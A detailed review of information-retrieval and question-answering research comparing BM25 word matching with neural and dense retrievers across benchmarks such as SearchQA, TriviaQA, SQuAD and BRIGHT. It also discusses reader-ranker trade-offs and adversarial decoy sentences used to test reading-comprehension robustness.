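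Guo and colleagues conclude that BM25 does better than neural models when questions share many words with their texts, and worse when they share few. This fits four of the five datasets when overlap is measured against the text surrounding the answer. The exception is SQuAD, where overlap is high but the neural model is slightly ahead. Overlap with the answer sentence alone doesn't predict the results, since it is lower for TriviaQA than for HotpotQA.

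Overlap also depends on length, because a long text will contain many of a question's words by chance. In TriviaQA the surrounding text averages 748 words, which helps explain its 74.2% overlap. In SearchQA it averages only 56 words but still contains more than half of the clue's words, because Google extracted the snippets in response to the clue. The text in SQuAD contains about the same share in 141 words, and the text in Natural Questions contains only 36.9% in 220 words.

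BM25's lead on SearchQA does not prove that the questions are easy to match, because it still got 64% of the clues wrong, even though each had 5.5 correct sentences in the pool on average. The pool holds about 28 sentences per clue, so a program that could recognise a clue's own snippets and then picked one of their sentences at random would score about 20%.

The lead also depends on how BM25 splits text into words. BM25 scored 35.9% with BERT's method, which ignores capital letters and breaks rare words into pieces. With a plainer method that leaves the text as it is, it scored 30.9%, just below the best neural model. On Natural Questions, the same change raised BM25's score from 10.1% to 25.3%.

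The way sentences are labeled right or wrong is also a problem. Guo and colleagues accepted any sentence in which the dataset marks the answer string, and in SearchQA and TriviaQA the marking is automatic. One TriviaQA question asks what Percy Spencer, a self-taught engineer from Maine, invented in the 1940s. The sentence labeled right is about the Raytheon Corporation selling the first commercial microwave oven in 1954, and it doesn't mention Spencer. BM25 returned a sentence about Spencer's birth in Maine and the neural model returned one about his better way of making magnetrons, and both count as wrong.

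The neural models were also trained on these loose labels, which probably put them at a disadvantage to BM25, since BM25 needs no training. A neural model tuned on SQuAD's 87,133 question-sentence pairs did just as well on SearchQA as one tuned on SearchQA's own 629,160 pairs. On TriviaQA, the SQuAD-tuned model scored 35.2%, compared with 32.6% for the model tuned on TriviaQA. Poor training data, rather than the questions themselves, may therefore explain part of BM25's lead on these two datasets.

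### When the person asking already knows the answer

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, offered an explanation of why word matching works so well on some datasets. They gave a system only the question and had it search all of English Wikipedia, cut into 13 million blocks of text. A BERT reader then took the answer from the best blocks. They tested this with two retrievers, BM25 and the dense retriever from their own system, ORQA.

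Lee and colleagues trained ORQA's retriever by taking random sentences from Wikipedia, treating each as a question, and having the retriever find the passage it came from. One such sentence describes animals that are slower than horses but have great stamina, and the retriever has to match it with a passage about zebras even though the sentence never mentions them. In 90% of cases they deleted the sentence from its passage so that the retriever couldn't just look for the same words. They left it in place the rest of the time because shared words are a useful sign of relevance. Always deleting the sentence lowered the system's score on Natural Questions by almost 10 points, while never deleting it lowered the score by 6 points, to almost exactly the level of BM25.

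These are exact-match test scores. The questions in WebQuestions come from Google's search suggestions, and those in CuratedTrec come from the logs of older search engines.

| Dataset | Did the writer know the answer? | BM25 | ORQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | No | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | No | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | Yes, and had the text in front of them | 33.2 | 20.2 |

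Lee and colleagues attribute the split to the question writer's goal. Someone who already knows the answer isn't looking for information and tends to put hints into the question. One TriviaQA question asks what L. Frank Baum, "author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz", called his home in Hollywood. Each hint gives BM25 more words to match. SQuAD's crowdworkers could also borrow words from the paragraph in front of them. People who ask a search engine "how many senators per state in the us" have neither the answer nor the text, so they don't know how the page that answers it will be worded. For that question, BM25 led the reader model to a passage on the Georgia state constitution and the answer 56, while ORQA found a passage on the US Senate and the answer "two".

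Datasets of real queries have a different bias, which Lee and colleagues consider milder. People usually find the answers afterwards with a search tool, so the dataset favours questions that the tool handles well. Natural Questions, for example, favours questions that Google handles well.

Lee and colleagues did not test SearchQA, but its *Jeopardy!* clues clearly belong with the questions whose writers knew the answer. The Beethoven clue gives the composer's age, the year, the number of the symphony and the sound of its opening. Nobody who needed to ask who wrote the symphony could supply all that. The clue writers did not have the snippets in front of them, so in this respect SearchQA is like TriviaQA. But Google then searched for text that fits the clue, which raises the overlap. In MultiReQA, the overlap between question and answer sentence is 37.8% for SearchQA, compared with 25.5% for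 TriviaQA and 43.0% for SQuAD.

The SQuAD result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a retriever trained on SQuAD learns to favour its 536 articles. Lee and colleagues held out some questions about the same articles as the training questions, and on these ORQA scored 26.5, which was 1.6 points behind BM25. On the test questions, which are about different articles, it was 13 points behind. Lee and colleagues advise against using SQuAD to train or test systems that search for their own texts.

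The TriviaQA result may also be partly due to ORQA's design. Its retriever represents each block of text with only 128 numbers, which can't record every name and date. When asked when *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down* came out, ORQA gave the date of a different book in the series, while BM25 matched the title and got the date right.

### Did later retrievers overturn the distinction?

A stronger dense retriever, DPR, appeared within a year. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained one BERT network to turn questions into vectors and another to do the same for passages. The networks learned to distinguish the right passage from passages that belonged to other questions and from one that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. DPR can connect a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* with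 a passage about "the villain Sauron", which BM25 would have difficulty finding.

Karpukhin and colleagues measured top-20 accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages contains the answer string. On TriviaQA, DPR scored 79.4% and BM25 66.9%, and exact match for the final answers was 56.8% with DPR and 52.4% with BM25. So BM25 lost its advantage on TriviaQA, even though the question writers knew the answers. On SQuAD, BM25 still led by 68.8% to 63.2%, which Karpukhin and colleagues attribute to the high lexical overlap between questions and passages and the small number of articles.

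However, Karpukhin and colleagues' BM25 scores were too low. In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) reran the published DPR models and ran their own BM25 program. Their DPR scores were almost the same as the original ones, but their BM25 scores were higher on all five datasets, including 76.4% on TriviaQA. They could not find the cause because Karpukhin and colleagues had not published their BM25 code.

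Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2020), in *Relevance-guided Supervision for OpenQA with ColBERT*, built a retriever that stores a vector for every word of a passage instead of one for the whole passage. For each word in the question, it finds the most similar word in the passage, then adds up these similarities. This is a softer form of word matching, in which "villain" can count as a near match for "bad guy" and an exact name still counts fully. Khattab and colleagues trained one version only on Bing queries, tuned another on each dataset, and tested both.

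The next table shows how many points of top-20 accuracy each learned retriever gained over BM25. The DPR columns are for a version trained on the first four datasets together, but not on SQuAD.

| Dataset | DPR, original BM25 | DPR, BM25 of Ma and colleagues | ColBERT, trained on Bing queries | ColBERT, tuned on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +20.3 | +16.6 | +15.1 | +21.3 |
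| WebQuestions | +20.0 | +12.6 | not tested | not tested |
| CuratedTrec | +18.2 | +8.1 | not tested | not tested |
| TriviaQA | +11.9 | +2.5 | +3.0 | +8.3 |
| SQuAD | −17.2 | −19.1 | +5.1 | +12.3 |

Learned retrievers can beat BM25 on every one of these datasets, including SQuAD. ColBERT leads on SQuAD even when trained on Bing queries, without having seen a SQuAD question, so its lead there does not come only from learning SQuAD's few articles. The distinction that Lee and colleagues drew still holds, but as a difference of degree. In every column, the gain is larger on Natural Questions, whose questions came from people seeking answers, than on TriviaQA or SQuAD. Against a properly run BM25, DPR gains only 2.5 points on TriviaQA, compared with 8 to 17 on the three datasets of real queries.

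None of these studies included SearchQA, so it is unknown whether BM25 would still lead there against a ColBERT-style retriever. TriviaQA is the nearest comparison, and the learned retriever seems most likely to show a small gain.

BM25 and DPR also find mostly different passages. Ma and colleagues compared the top 20 passages from each and found that only 4.5% to 9.2% of all the passages in the two lists appeared in both, depending on the dataset. Combining the two scores raised top-20 accuracy on TriviaQA to 82.6%, better than either alone. This suggests that a dense retriever that beats BM25 is doing a partly different job.

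### Rare names and word order

Knowing who wrote the questions is not enough to predict which method will do better. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, generated questions from a database of facts with 24 fixed templates, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The only distinctive words in each question are a name. BM25 had a top-20 accuracy of 72.0%, while DPR reached 49.7% when trained on Natural Questions and 56.7% when trained on four datasets. On birthplace questions, BM25 scored 75.3% and DPR 25.4%.

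DPR did well on famous people and things but much worse on obscure ones, whereas BM25 was less sensitive to fame because it weights rare names most heavily. Sciavolino and colleagues then trained DPR on birthplace questions about people whose names did not appear in the test questions. Its accuracy on birthplace questions rose to 73.9%, almost as high as BM25's, but its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%. The weakness therefore comes from training, not from dense retrieval itself, but it is hard to fix for one kind of question without harming another. *Jeopardy!* clues often contain names too, which gives BM25 another advantage on SearchQA besides the hints.

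Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, approached the problem by training a dense model to copy BM25. They used 37 million Wikipedia sentences as queries and BM25's own rankings as the target, then joined the result to DPR. The combination beat BM25 on SQuAD, by 73.0% to 71.1%, and on the template questions, by 73.6% to 70.8%. (They averaged over questions instead of templates, which is why their BM25 score on the template questions differs slightly.)

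They also shuffled the words of each question in Natural Questions. BM25's top-20 accuracy stayed at 62.3% because it ignores word order, while DPR's fell from 77.4% to 69.4%, so DPR is sensitive to how a question is put together. But DPR was still 7 points ahead of BM25, compared with 15 points before. Nearly half of its lead comes from something that doesn't need word order, most likely the ability to match related words. This supports a weaker form of the relevance hypothesis, that much of what looks like better understanding in a retriever may just be better matching.

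### Word matching in 2026

Current dense retrievers have a larger lead over BM25 on many tests. *RARE* (2026) measures how much of the information needed to answer a question appears in the first ten texts a retriever returns. On general Wikipedia articles, a commercial OpenAI model scored 92.8% and BM25 scored 64.6%. The lead was much smaller in collections of financial, legal and patent documents, where many texts resemble one another. On the financial documents, the scores were 67.7% and 59.9%.

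*The Fusion Tax* (2026) scores retrievers on seven search collections from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant texts are nearer the top of the first ten results. On a collection about Covid-19, Qwen3-Embedding, a dense retriever from Alibaba, scored 0.892 and BM25 scored 0.656. BM25's score depends on the program that computes it, as it did in the comparison with DPR. A common Python version of BM25 scored 0.459 on the same collection, and using that version would have nearly doubled Qwen3-Embedding's apparent lead.

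Benchmark developers now often have a language model write the questions. The model sees the text while it writes, as SQuAD's crowdworkers did, and may copy its words. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) treats this as the most serious objection to one of its two test sets, which has machine-written questions about Wikipedia articles. The paper filters out questions that share long runs of words with the text and paraphrases the rest. It then checks how often BM25 ranks a correct passage first, and takes the low rate as evidence that the filters worked. The other test set, QASPER, has human-written questions about research papers, and BM25 ranks a correct passage first for 22.7% of them.

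## Is choosing the right snippet most of the work, and does choosing take understanding?

Finding a passage and extracting the answer from it are different tasks, and the score for the final answer doesn't show how well a system did each one. Researchers can separate their effects by changing the ranker, keeping the reader the same, and measuring how much the score changes.

### Two scores for one answer

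Lee and colleagues, whose dense retriever ORQA beat BM25 on real search queries, described the division in a form that fits most of these systems. A candidate answer is a pair made up of a block of text b and a span s inside it. For a question q, the system scores each pair:

S(b, s, q) = S_retr(b, q) + S_read(b, s, q)

S_retr depends only on the question and the block, so it is the ranker's score. S_read also depends on the span, so it is the reader's score. ORQA returns the text of the highest-scoring pair of block and span. It has more than 2,000 possible spans in each of its 13 million Wikipedia blocks, so it chooses from at least 26 billion pairs, compared with about 5,400 spans for a SearchQA clue.

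If the scores are logarithms of probabilities, adding them is the same as multiplying the probability that the block is the right one by the probability that the span is the answer in that block. Suppose the ranker gives block A a probability of 0.6 and block B 0.3, while the reader gives its best span a probability of 0.3 in A and 0.9 in B. The products are 0.18 for A and 0.27 for B, so the system answers from B although the ranker rated A higher. A reader can therefore make up for a weak ranker, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes to a benchmark score.

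Dhingra and colleagues split the results in a similar way for Quasar-T, their set of trivia questions. Search accuracy is the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer, and reading accuracy is the share of those questions that the reader gets right. Their product is the overall accuracy. BiDAF, the reader used in ActiveQA, got ten sentences per question. These contained the answer for 54% of the test questions, and BiDAF answered 47.6% of those correctly, for an overall exact match of 25.9%. So search failed about half the time, and reading failed about half the time when the answer was present. The two rates are linked, because retrieving more text raises search accuracy and lowers reading accuracy. BiDAF's reading accuracy also depends on choosing among the ten sentences, so it partly measures ranking.

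Dhingra and colleagues also tried a reader with no grasp of language, which returns the candidate answer that occurs most often in the retrieved sentences. It got 1.5% of the questions right. When it skipped words that appear in the question, it got 15.3% right, about three-fifths of BiDAF's score. They chose the number of sentences separately for each version. Dunn and colleagues did not try this obvious fix on SearchQA. The result supports the suspicion that much of a reader's score comes from good search.

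### What a better ranker adds

The best-known evidence that selection is hard comes from *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), which introduced the DrQA system. Its ranker uses TF-IDF to pick a few Wikipedia articles. In the formula above, S_retr is 0 for those articles and minus infinity for the rest, so the reader alone chooses among their paragraphs. On SQuAD, the reader's exact match was 69.5% when it received the right paragraph and 27.1% when DrQA searched Wikipedia.

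Failed searches explain only part of this fall. The retrieved articles contained the answer for 77.8% of the questions. If the reader had still answered 69.5% of those correctly, DrQA would have scored 54.1%. So about 15 of the 42 lost points came from articles that lacked the answer, and about 27 from the reader doing worse when they had it. Some of those 27 points must come from the difficulty of choosing among hundreds of paragraphs, but *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* attributes a large part of the drop to SQuAD's questions. Some questions make little sense without the paragraph they came from, such as one asking which other AAA auto club "chose to simplify the divide".

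In *R3*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017) trained a ranker to choose among the sentences that a search engine returns for each Quasar-T question. No one had labeled which sentences support the answer, so they used reinforcement learning. The ranker picked a sentence, a reader model took an answer from it, and the ranker received a reward of 2 for an exact match with the correct answer, the F1 score for a partial match and −1 for no match. This trains the ranker to favour sentences that lead the reader model to the correct answer.

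The trained ranker put a sentence containing the answer first for 40.3% of the questions, compared with 19.7% for the search engine. But adding the ranker to an unchanged reader raised exact match only from 31.4% to 33.1%, and training the two together raised it to 34.1%. The gain is small partly because the reader was already ranking answers. Without a ranker, it took an answer from each of 50 sentences and returned the one it scored highest.

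Wang and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect ranker could add. They took the reader's five highest-scoring answers, each from a different sentence, and counted the question as correct if any of them was right. Exact match rose to 49.2%, almost 18 points above the reader alone. This is a generous upper bound because it counts right answers taken from sentences that don't support them. Some reading errors remain even so. The retrieved sentences contain the answer for 68% of test questions, so for up to 19% of test questions the answer was available but not among the reader's top five.

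A ranker for whole paragraphs had similar results. *Ranking Paragraphs for Improving Answer Recall in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2018) adds a new ranker between DrQA's search and its reader. The ranker estimates the probability that a paragraph contains the answer by comparing question and paragraph vectors, as a dense retriever does. The system retrieves 20 articles and reads the 200 best paragraphs. A fuller version also counts the ranker's scores when choosing the final answer, and adds up the scores of identical answers from different paragraphs. These are the exact-match scores. WikiMovies is a set of questions about films.

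| Dataset | DrQA, reader trained on SQuAD | DrQA, tuned on each dataset | DrQA with paragraph ranker | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 27.1 | 28.4 | 28.5 | 30.2 |
| CuratedTrec | 19.7 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| WebQuestions | 11.8 | 19.5 | 18.0 | 19.9 |
| WikiMovies | 24.5 | 34.3 | 33.4 | 39.1 |

Lee, Yun and colleagues report that the fuller version improves on the best earlier system of its kind by an average of 7.8%. This is the mean of four relative gains, and most of it comes from a gain of 24.7% on CuratedTrec. The other three average 2.2%.

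How much the ranker alone helped depends on the baseline. It added between 1.4 and 8.9 points compared with the DrQA reader trained only on SQuAD. Lee, Yun and colleagues write that they "pretrain" their reader on SQuAD, which suggests they then tuned it on each dataset. If they did, the tuned DrQA is the fairer comparison, and against it the ranker added about a point on CuratedTrec, made no difference on SQuAD and lowered the score by about a point on the other two datasets. The ranker's scores helped much more in choosing the final answer. On CuratedTrec, combining identical answers raised exact match from 26.8% to 28.2%, and including the ranker's scores raised it to 35.4%.

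Htut, Bowman and Cho (2018) showed in *Training a Ranking Function for Open-Domain Question Answering* that judging a ranker by whether it finds text containing the answer, the test used so far, can be misleading. They built two rankers for Quasar-T and gave the top five passages from each to the same DrQA reader. The sentence-meaning ranker uses InferSent, a network that turns a sentence into one vector meant to capture its general meaning. The word-pair ranker compares every question word with every passage word and ignores word order.

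| Order of passages | Top passage contains answer (%) | One of top five contains answer (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 19.7 | 44.3 | 19.6 |
| Sentence-meaning ranker | 36.1 | 56.7 | 31.2 |
| Word-pair ranker | 51.4 | 70.3 | 26.0 |

The word-pair ranker put the answer in the top five passages more often than the sentence-meaning ranker, but it led to fewer correct answers. Dividing exact match by the share of questions with the answer in the top five gives a reading accuracy of about 55% with the sentence-meaning ranker and 37% with the word-pair ranker. One question is about a country whose name refers to the equator. The word-pair ranker's top passage was about a beach resort in Ecuador and did not mention the equator, while the sentence-meaning ranker's top passage explained that the name is Spanish for "equator". Htut and colleagues suspect that the word-pair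 ranker had learned to guess the answer by favouring words that often occur with the question's words. That was enough to find passages containing "Ecuador", but it didn't give the reader a sentence that linked the country to the question.

These experiments support the relevance hypothesis's claim that selection is a large share of the difficulty. On Quasar-T, changing only the order of the passages raised the same reader's score from 19.6% to 31.2%. But the experiments don't show that the remaining reading is trivial. The best evidence that it is easy comes from SQuAD, where DrQA's reader, given the right paragraph, came within 7.5 points of the human exact match of 77.0%. On Quasar-T, though, the readers missed many answers that were in the passages they were given, and how many they missed depended on whether the passages supported the answer or just contained it.

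### When judging relevance takes understanding

Buck and colleagues contrast rewarding relevance with rewarding deep language understanding. The contrast assumes that a system can judge relevance without much understanding, and that is not always so. Wang and colleagues give the question "What is the largest island in the Philippines?" BM25 ranked these sentences in this order:

1. A sentence that calls Mindanao the second largest island in the Philippines.
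2. A sentence that calls Luzon the largest island.
3. A sentence that places Manila on Luzon and calls Manila the largest city.

All three share most of their important words with the question. To put the Luzon sentence first, a ranker has to distinguish "largest" from "second largest" and notice that "largest" in the Manila sentence describes a city. A teacher could test a pupil's reading on either point. Wang and colleagues built their ranker from a network designed for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is usually considered a test of understanding.

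Names can mislead in the same way. For the question "What position does Von Miller play?", the top result from DrQA's TF-IDF search was an article about Ferdinand von Miller, a nineteenth-century metal caster from Munich. The ranker that Lee, Yun and colleagues trained moved up paragraphs about the American football player, two of which give his position as linebacker.

Much of the disagreement is about what "relevance" means. If a relevant text is one about the same subject as the question, counting words is a reasonable way to find it, and ranking by relevance is different from understanding. If a relevant text has to support the answer, a program that always ranked the right text first would already have done most of the comprehension. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) takes a middle position, defining relevance as an estimate of how likely a text is to contain useful evidence. This estimate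 can't establish whether the evidence is sufficient. Lee and colleagues argue that finding text for a question takes more language understanding than ordinary search because people ask about things they don't know, so their questions leave out information that the right text contains.

*Jeopardy!* clues also leave things out, but on purpose. The SearchQA clue for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony includes the sound "Da-Da-Duhg", which few pages about the symphony are likely to contain. Matching still works because the clue also gives the year and the symphony's number. If the clue gave only the sound and the composer's age, a ranker would have to connect the sound with the music and work out who was 33 when he wrote it.

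SearchQA probably contains few clues this obscure, because Dunn and colleagues' filters favour clues that Google could already handle. The objection therefore weakens the general contrast between relevance and understanding more than it weakens the claim about SearchQA.

### BRIGHT: relevant texts with different wording

Su, Yen and colleagues (2024) built *BRIGHT*, a benchmark of almost 1,400 queries in 12 datasets, from cases in which relevant texts don't resemble the query. Many of the queries are posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and their relevant documents are web pages linked in the answers. Others are programming or mathematics problems, for which a relevant document might be a theorem that helps solve the problem.

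An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose the query is "Show that among any 13 people, two were born in the same month." The pigeonhole principle solves it: "If n + 1 objects go into n boxes, some box holds more than one." The two texts share no words and have different subjects. To see that the theorem is relevant, a reader has to treat the months as boxes and the people as objects.

BRIGHT scores systems with nDCG@10, which rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. In its simplest form, a relevant document at rank i contributes 1 / log2(i + 1), and the total is divided by the highest total possible for that query. If a query has one relevant document, the score is 100 when that document is first, 63 when it is second and 29 when it is tenth.

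Su and colleagues reported an average score of 14.5 for BM25 on BRIGHT. Dense retrievers did little better. One that had scored 59.0 on a general retrieval leaderboard scored 18.3.

Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, first got 13.7 when they tried to reproduce the BM25 result. They traced the difference to an unusual version of the formula. Standard BM25 counts every repetition of a query word in full. The program Su and colleagues used limits repetitions and corrects for length in the query as it does in documents, and it multiplies by the idf weight twice, which favours rare words even more. This matters because BRIGHT's queries are long, with dataset averages of 44 to 200 words or word pieces. With the same version and exact document lengths, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues got 14.5 as well, and so did *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*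 (2026), which reran the original program. The extra weighting slightly lowered the average score across 75 tasks from BRIGHT and five other benchmark collections, so it is not a general improvement.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also found that up to 38% of the documents in a BRIGHT dataset are duplicates. In some cases only one copy counts as relevant, so a system can lose credit for returning another. Correcting this changed the averages for the Stack Exchange datasets by at most half a point, far less than the gaps between methods in the table below.

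The first six rows come from Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, and the last comes from INF, the developer of INF-X-Retriever. SPLADE-v3 is a neural model that weights words and adds related ones, and BGE is a general-purpose dense retriever. Reason-Embed is a dense retriever trained to separate helpful documents from ones that look plausible but don't help.

| Method | All 12 datasets | Stack Exchange (7) | Coding (2) | Theorems (3) |
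|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BM25 | 13.7 | 17.0 | 14.5 | 5.3 |
| BM25 with query weighting | 14.8 | 17.6 | 16.5 | 7.2 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 15.6 | 17.5 | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| BGE | 13.8 | 15.7 | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| Reason-Embed | 36.9 | 42.4 | 24.6 | 32.5 |
| Reason-Embed, re-ranked by gpt-oss-120b | 40.3 | 46.6 | 26.9 | 34.3 |
| INF-X-Retriever | 63.4 | 68.3 | 55.3 | 57.7 |

The largest gap in the table is between retrievers that look for texts resembling the query, in wording or subject, and the much higher-scoring ones trained or designed to find texts that help with it. BM25, BGE and SPLADE-v3 are all in the first group and score about the same, even though BGE and SPLADE-v3 can match different words with similar meanings. On one of the theorem datasets, BM25 with query weighting scored 4.9 and Reason-Embed 45.5.

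Results from combining rankings support the same conclusion. Adding BM25's results to BGE's raised the overall score from 13.8 to as much as 17.7, but adding them to Reason-Embed's lowered it from 36.9 to 35.9 or less. Coding was an exception, probably because exact function and library names are useful clues there.

Word matching can still do the final ranking if another system reasons about the query first. When Su and colleagues had GPT-4 reason about each query and searched with its output instead, BM25's score rose from 14.5 to 27.0, slightly above every dense retriever they tested with the same text. For the birthday problem, GPT-4 might name the pigeonhole principle, and BM25 could then match that name. *Learning When to Think* (2026) also reports that rewriting queries with GPT-4 helps word-matching retrievers most. Its own system, AURA, reasons inside the retriever and scored 34.7,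 compared with 28.9 for the best system tested without reasoning at query time.

How much re-ranking helps depends on the model that judges relevance. On the BRIGHT leaderboard, MiniLM, a small neural re-ranker, lowered BM25's score from 14.5 to 8.3 when it reordered the top 100 documents, and GPT-4 raised it only to 17.0. In tests by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, a newer language model, gpt-oss-120b, reordered the top 100 documents from a combination of BM25 and SPLADE-v3 and raised the score from 17.5 to 33.4. The documents themselves did not change, so the whole gain came from better judgments of which ones would help.

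INF-X-Retriever ranked first on BRIGHT in December 2025 with a score of 63.4, and the next system scored 46.8. A language model first reduces the query to what the person needs, and a dense retriever then ranks the documents in a single pass. The search agent in *A New Role for Relevance*, from July 2026, scored 53.4 on four of the Stack Exchange datasets, and INF-X-Retriever averages 69.6 on the same four.

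## What happens when shared words mislead or are removed?

In BRIGHT, relevant documents differ from the queries in wording because of where Su and colleagues found them. Other researchers changed the text on purpose, either by adding a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it or by hiding a fact in it that shares almost no words with the question. A system that relies on matching words should do badly in both cases.

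### Planting a decoy

Buck and colleagues cited one such experiment in support of the relevance hypothesis. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs and left the questions and correct answers unchanged. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", they built the sentence as follows:

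1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with the nearest word in a set of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program invents an answer. It assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types, each of which has a fixed fake answer. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
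3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

This produces up to five decoys per question. In the main test, Jia and Liang tried all of them on a system and scored its worst answer. In a milder test, they added one decoy at random. Across 16 published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 in the main test and to 46.6 in the milder one. BiDAF, the reader in ActiveQA, fell from 75.5 to 34.3. In the four systems they examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the decoy.

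People did much better than the models. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 in the main test, but part of that drop came from ordinary mistakes rather than the decoys, because the test used the worst of five attempts. With one random decoy, people scored 89.2.

One of the published decoys suggests that the systems were not counting shared words. The question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. According to the paragraph, John Elway won that game at age 38, and the decoy is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A version of BiDAF switched its answer from Elway to Dean. BM25 would not have picked the decoy. If the paragraph's four sentences are the whole collection and function words are left out, the Elway sentence scores 0.50 and the decoy 0.14, because only the Elway sentence contains "38" and "XXXIII".

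The decoy works on BiDAF because it is a near match. Neural readers represent words as vectors, in which 37 is close to 38 and XXXIV is close to XXXIII, and step 1 picks replacements that are close in this way. Jia and Liang call the fault overstability, meaning that a system's answer doesn't change when a small edit changes a sentence's meaning. Exact matches, by contrast, protected the systems. The question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of the cases where the stronger version of BiDAF resisted the decoys, and in 21.0% of the cases where it failed.

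Two further tests used nonsensical strings of ten words. In the first, a search program chose the words that most reduced a particular system's score, many of them from the question, and average F1 across four systems fell from 75.7 to 6.7. In the second, the program could choose only common English words, and average F1 still fell to 46.1. Relevance ranking does not easily explain the second result, because a string of common words is not relevant to anything. The result suggests that these systems also had weaknesses that have little to do with relevance ranking.

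### Training on decoys and harder questions

Training on decoys helped BiDAF mainly against decoys like those it had seen. Jia and Liang trained it on SQuAD with a machine-made decoy added to each paragraph, and its F1 on the decoy test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, almost as high as its score on ordinary questions. They then moved the decoys from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". On this test, the retrained system scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and reject a few names it had seen in the decoys.

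Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used this kind of retraining to diagnose why a system fails. They give a trained system a small number of the difficult examples to learn from. If it quickly does well on both the difficult and the original test, the original training data probably lacked variety, and the system was capable of the task. If nothing improves, the system itself is probably at fault. In a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a system did worse when the meaningless phrase "and true is true" was added to the end of a sentence. Training on a hundred such examples closed over 90% of the gap, so the fault was in the original training data.

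The results with the SQuAD decoys were less clear. With 400 decoy examples, BiDAF recovered more than 60% of its lost F1 but got worse on ordinary SQuAD questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that it, too, learned that the decoy always comes last. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) dealt with this by also testing systems on decoys placed at the start of the paragraph and at random positions.

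Another response was to write harder questions. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds over 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to look like answerable ones. A strong system that had an F1 of 86 on the original SQuAD scored 66 on the new version. The new questions test a weakness that SearchQA's filters don't address. Each comes with a paragraph on the right subject, so a system has to detect that the text doesn't support any answer, and checking whether the text is relevant isn't enough.

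### Stronger models

Language models that had read large amounts of text before training on SQuAD coped much better with decoys. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collected the scores of two of them alongside ReasoNet, the system with the highest original score among Jia and Liang's 16. These are F1 scores:

| Test | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) | People |
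|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| One random decoy | 50 | 72 | 77 | 89 |
| Worst of up to five decoys | 39 | 64 | 69 | 80 |

A random decoy lowered ReasoNet's score by 31 points, BERT's by 15, XLNet's by 12 and people's by 3. BERT and XLNet were still easier to mislead than people, but most of the gap had closed within two years without special training on decoys. Bowman objects to papers that cite the 2017 failures as if they described current systems, a habit he calls underclaiming. The same caution applies to the relevance hypothesis, since Buck and colleagues cited results on systems that predate BERT.

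Training methods meant to make systems robust did little specifically to help them resist decoys. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained BERT on inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. The resulting system had the best score on the hardest decoys, but mainly because it was better at SQuAD in general.

There seems to be no published score for a 2026 model on the original decoys, but related tests on later models show a similar, smaller weakness. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) gave GPT-4 questions that require combining facts, along with invented paragraphs that lead step by step to a wrong answer. Its F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs, and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. The test used only 250 questions, and the two starting scores differ by four points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.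 *Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that distracting texts easily mislead even reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

ReasoNet scored 81 on SQuAD but often couldn't tell a sentence that answers a question from one that resembles it. A system could therefore score high on SQuAD without reliably making that distinction, which supports the relevance hypothesis. But this doesn't show that every high-scoring system did so. BERT and XLNet beat ReasoNet by only six to eight points on ordinary SQuAD but by 25 to 30 points on the hardest decoys, an improvement that was largely invisible in the original scores.

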